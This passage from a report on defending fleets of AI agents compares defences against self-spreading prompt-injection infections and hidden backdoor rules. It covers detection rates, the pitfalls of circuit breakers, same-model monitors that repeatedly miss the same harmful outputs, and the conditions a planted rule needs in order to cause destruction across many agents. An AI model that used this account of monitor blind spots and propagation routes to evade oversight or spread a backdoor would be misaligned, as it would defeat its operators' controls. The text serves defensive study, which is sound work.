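| Cowpox | 128, one model | Peak infection fell from 99–100% to 55–78% | Fixed attacks, plus one adapted to the defence |
| Self-examination (Ma and colleagues) | 128, one model per run | At most 5.5% ever infected | Fixed attacks in the main tests |
| Supplying the source (Wang and Mannby) | Chains ending in one of five aggregators | Errors fell from 95–98% to 0 of 780 | Forgeries fixed in advance |
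| Trust regulation (*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*) | 6, three models | R fell from 1.08 to 0.81 | Three preset types |

In the adapted attack on Cowpox, the attacker obtained the cure and used it to build a new altered image, which entered the system at round 65. The new image caused a second wave with a lower peak than the first, so some immunity carried over. But the defence's designers devised this attack, and outsiders with more time might devise a stronger one. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* calls its adversary adaptive, but the three attacks it reports do not change in response to the defence.

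### Circuit breakers and false alarms

A circuit breaker stops activity automatically when a measurement crosses a limit. American stock exchanges, for example, pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. Suppose the company's breaker holds all messages between agents once it counts 50 nearly identical ones within five minutes. In the example with an R of 4, it would trip after 13 or 14 minutes, with 60 to 70 agents affected. If the limit were ten messages, it would trip after seven or eight minutes, with about 13 agents affected.

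The lower limit would also cause the breaker to trip more often for harmless reasons, such as an office announcement that many agents forward. If the breaker stops the whole fleet and staff need an hour to restart it, one false alarm a week takes up 0.6% of the agents' working time, and one a day takes up 4%. People also learn to override the breaker when false alarms are frequent, and an attacker could trip it on purpose to halt the company's work. A breaker that blocks only messages between agents does less harm, because agents can continue with tasks that don't require contact with each other.

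Rare infections make even a good detector unreliable. The self-examination defence detected about 95% of infected agents and wrongly flagged about 7% of healthy ones. If ten of the company's 1,000 agents were infected, it would flag nine or ten of them along with about 67 healthy agents, so about seven in eight alarms would be false. In the researchers' own test, most alarms were correct because infection was far more common. (Ma and colleagues put the infected share at 70%, though their accuracy figures fit 30%.)

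Disabling suspected agents can also reduce accuracy. In the trust-regulation experiment, tightening the limit on false claims from 20% to 10% raised the average number of disabled agents from 1.21 to 1.92 out of six. False claims fell from 7.2% to 6.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 86.7% to 84.1%. A 40% limit was no better, since it disabled few agents but let more false claims through.

### A monitor built on the model it watches

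Cowpox's inspector runs on the same model as the agents it protects. In a single check, false alarms made up 2.8% of all outputs tested, harmful and harmless together, and missed harmful outputs made up 12.5%. When Wu and colleagues checked each output three times and flagged it if any check raised a warning, misses fell to 3.0% and false alarms rose to 7.9%. Misses would probably have fallen below 1% if the three checks had erred independently, so the model evidently tends to miss the same outputs repeatedly.

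Cowpox can tolerate this weakness because defended agents usually encounter the altered image many times, and one detection is enough to start the cure. A monitor that has only one chance to stop a payment cannot make up for a miss. A bad update could also make the agents worse and, at the same time, make the monitor less able to detect the problem.

Running the monitor on a different model from the agents helps against a compromised update, though different models still share many errors. An easier step is to keep the monitor on an older, fixed version while the agents move to the new one. Some checks need only an ordinary program, which can count messages, compare payments with a limit or refuse to send data to an unknown address, and which doesn't follow instructions in a payload.

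### Combinations that close every route

Matsuoka asks which controls would prevent a hidden rule from causing destruction across a fleet, whether the rule arrives in a tampered release, through planted memories or files, or from other agents. Every route depends on the same six conditions: a harmful rule is present, it survives until it is needed, its trigger is met, the agent has permission to act, a valuable target is within reach, and detection and recovery fail. Each route also needs its own way to reach many agents.

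| What to block | Why this closes every route |
|---|---|
| Any one of the six common conditions | All routes need all six |
| Broadcast triggers, and copying between agents | A rule from a release or a planted file needs a broadcast trigger, and the remaining route needs copying |
| Tampered releases, later planting, and copying between agents | No route can reach enough agents |

Each combination is minimal, so leaving out any part reopens a route. Checking the model file addresses only tampered releases, and a clean model can still read a planted memory or a payload from another agent. The check can also miss tampering. Matsuoka describes a Microsoft scanner that found 36 of 41 poisoned models with no false alarms on 13 clean ones, but the models had at most 14 billion parameters. Filtering prompts may stop some triggers, but it doesn't remove a rule already in place, and a filter on outside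 messages doesn't stop copying between agents.

The simplest entry in the table is the hardest to apply to some of the six conditions, because nobody can reliably prove that a model contains no hidden rule or recognise every trigger. Permissions and recovery are more practical targets, because software outside the model can control them. The company could route every action through a program that refuses bulk deletions, and keep backups that no agent has the credentials to access. The backups would not prevent the first deletion, but the company could use them to restore the data.

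Such controls work only if every action passes through them, including background jobs and automatic retries. They also restrict useful work. CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted text from controlling an agent's actions, completed 67% of the tasks in a standard benchmark with its security guarantee in place. Blocking routes to the fleet restricts useful work less in some cases, but it requires several controls to work at once. A company that connects its agents to a new supplier may also reopen a route without noticing.

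### Rules on shared dependencies

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, probably comes closest to a binding rule on shared dependencies. Firms must keep a register of their technology suppliers, including important subcontractors for critical functions. Before signing a contract for a critical function, they must consider whether it would make them too dependent on one supplier, and they need a plan for leaving that supplier.

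The register could show that a bank's email, coding and purchasing agents come from three vendors but run on one model. But the law does not require the bank to record how those agents are connected or to have a second model. European supervisors can also oversee critical suppliers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but none that mainly develops AI models.

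Outside finance, the measures available depend largely on who controls the agents. In work for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several govern under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. They find that controls are further beyond a single company's reach at each step, and that standards for identifying agents and methods for testing groups of them are still missing. They describe these gaps but don't recommend policy. A company can pause its own 1,000 agents within minutes, but it can't pause a supplier's agents or find out which model they run on unless the contract gives it that right.
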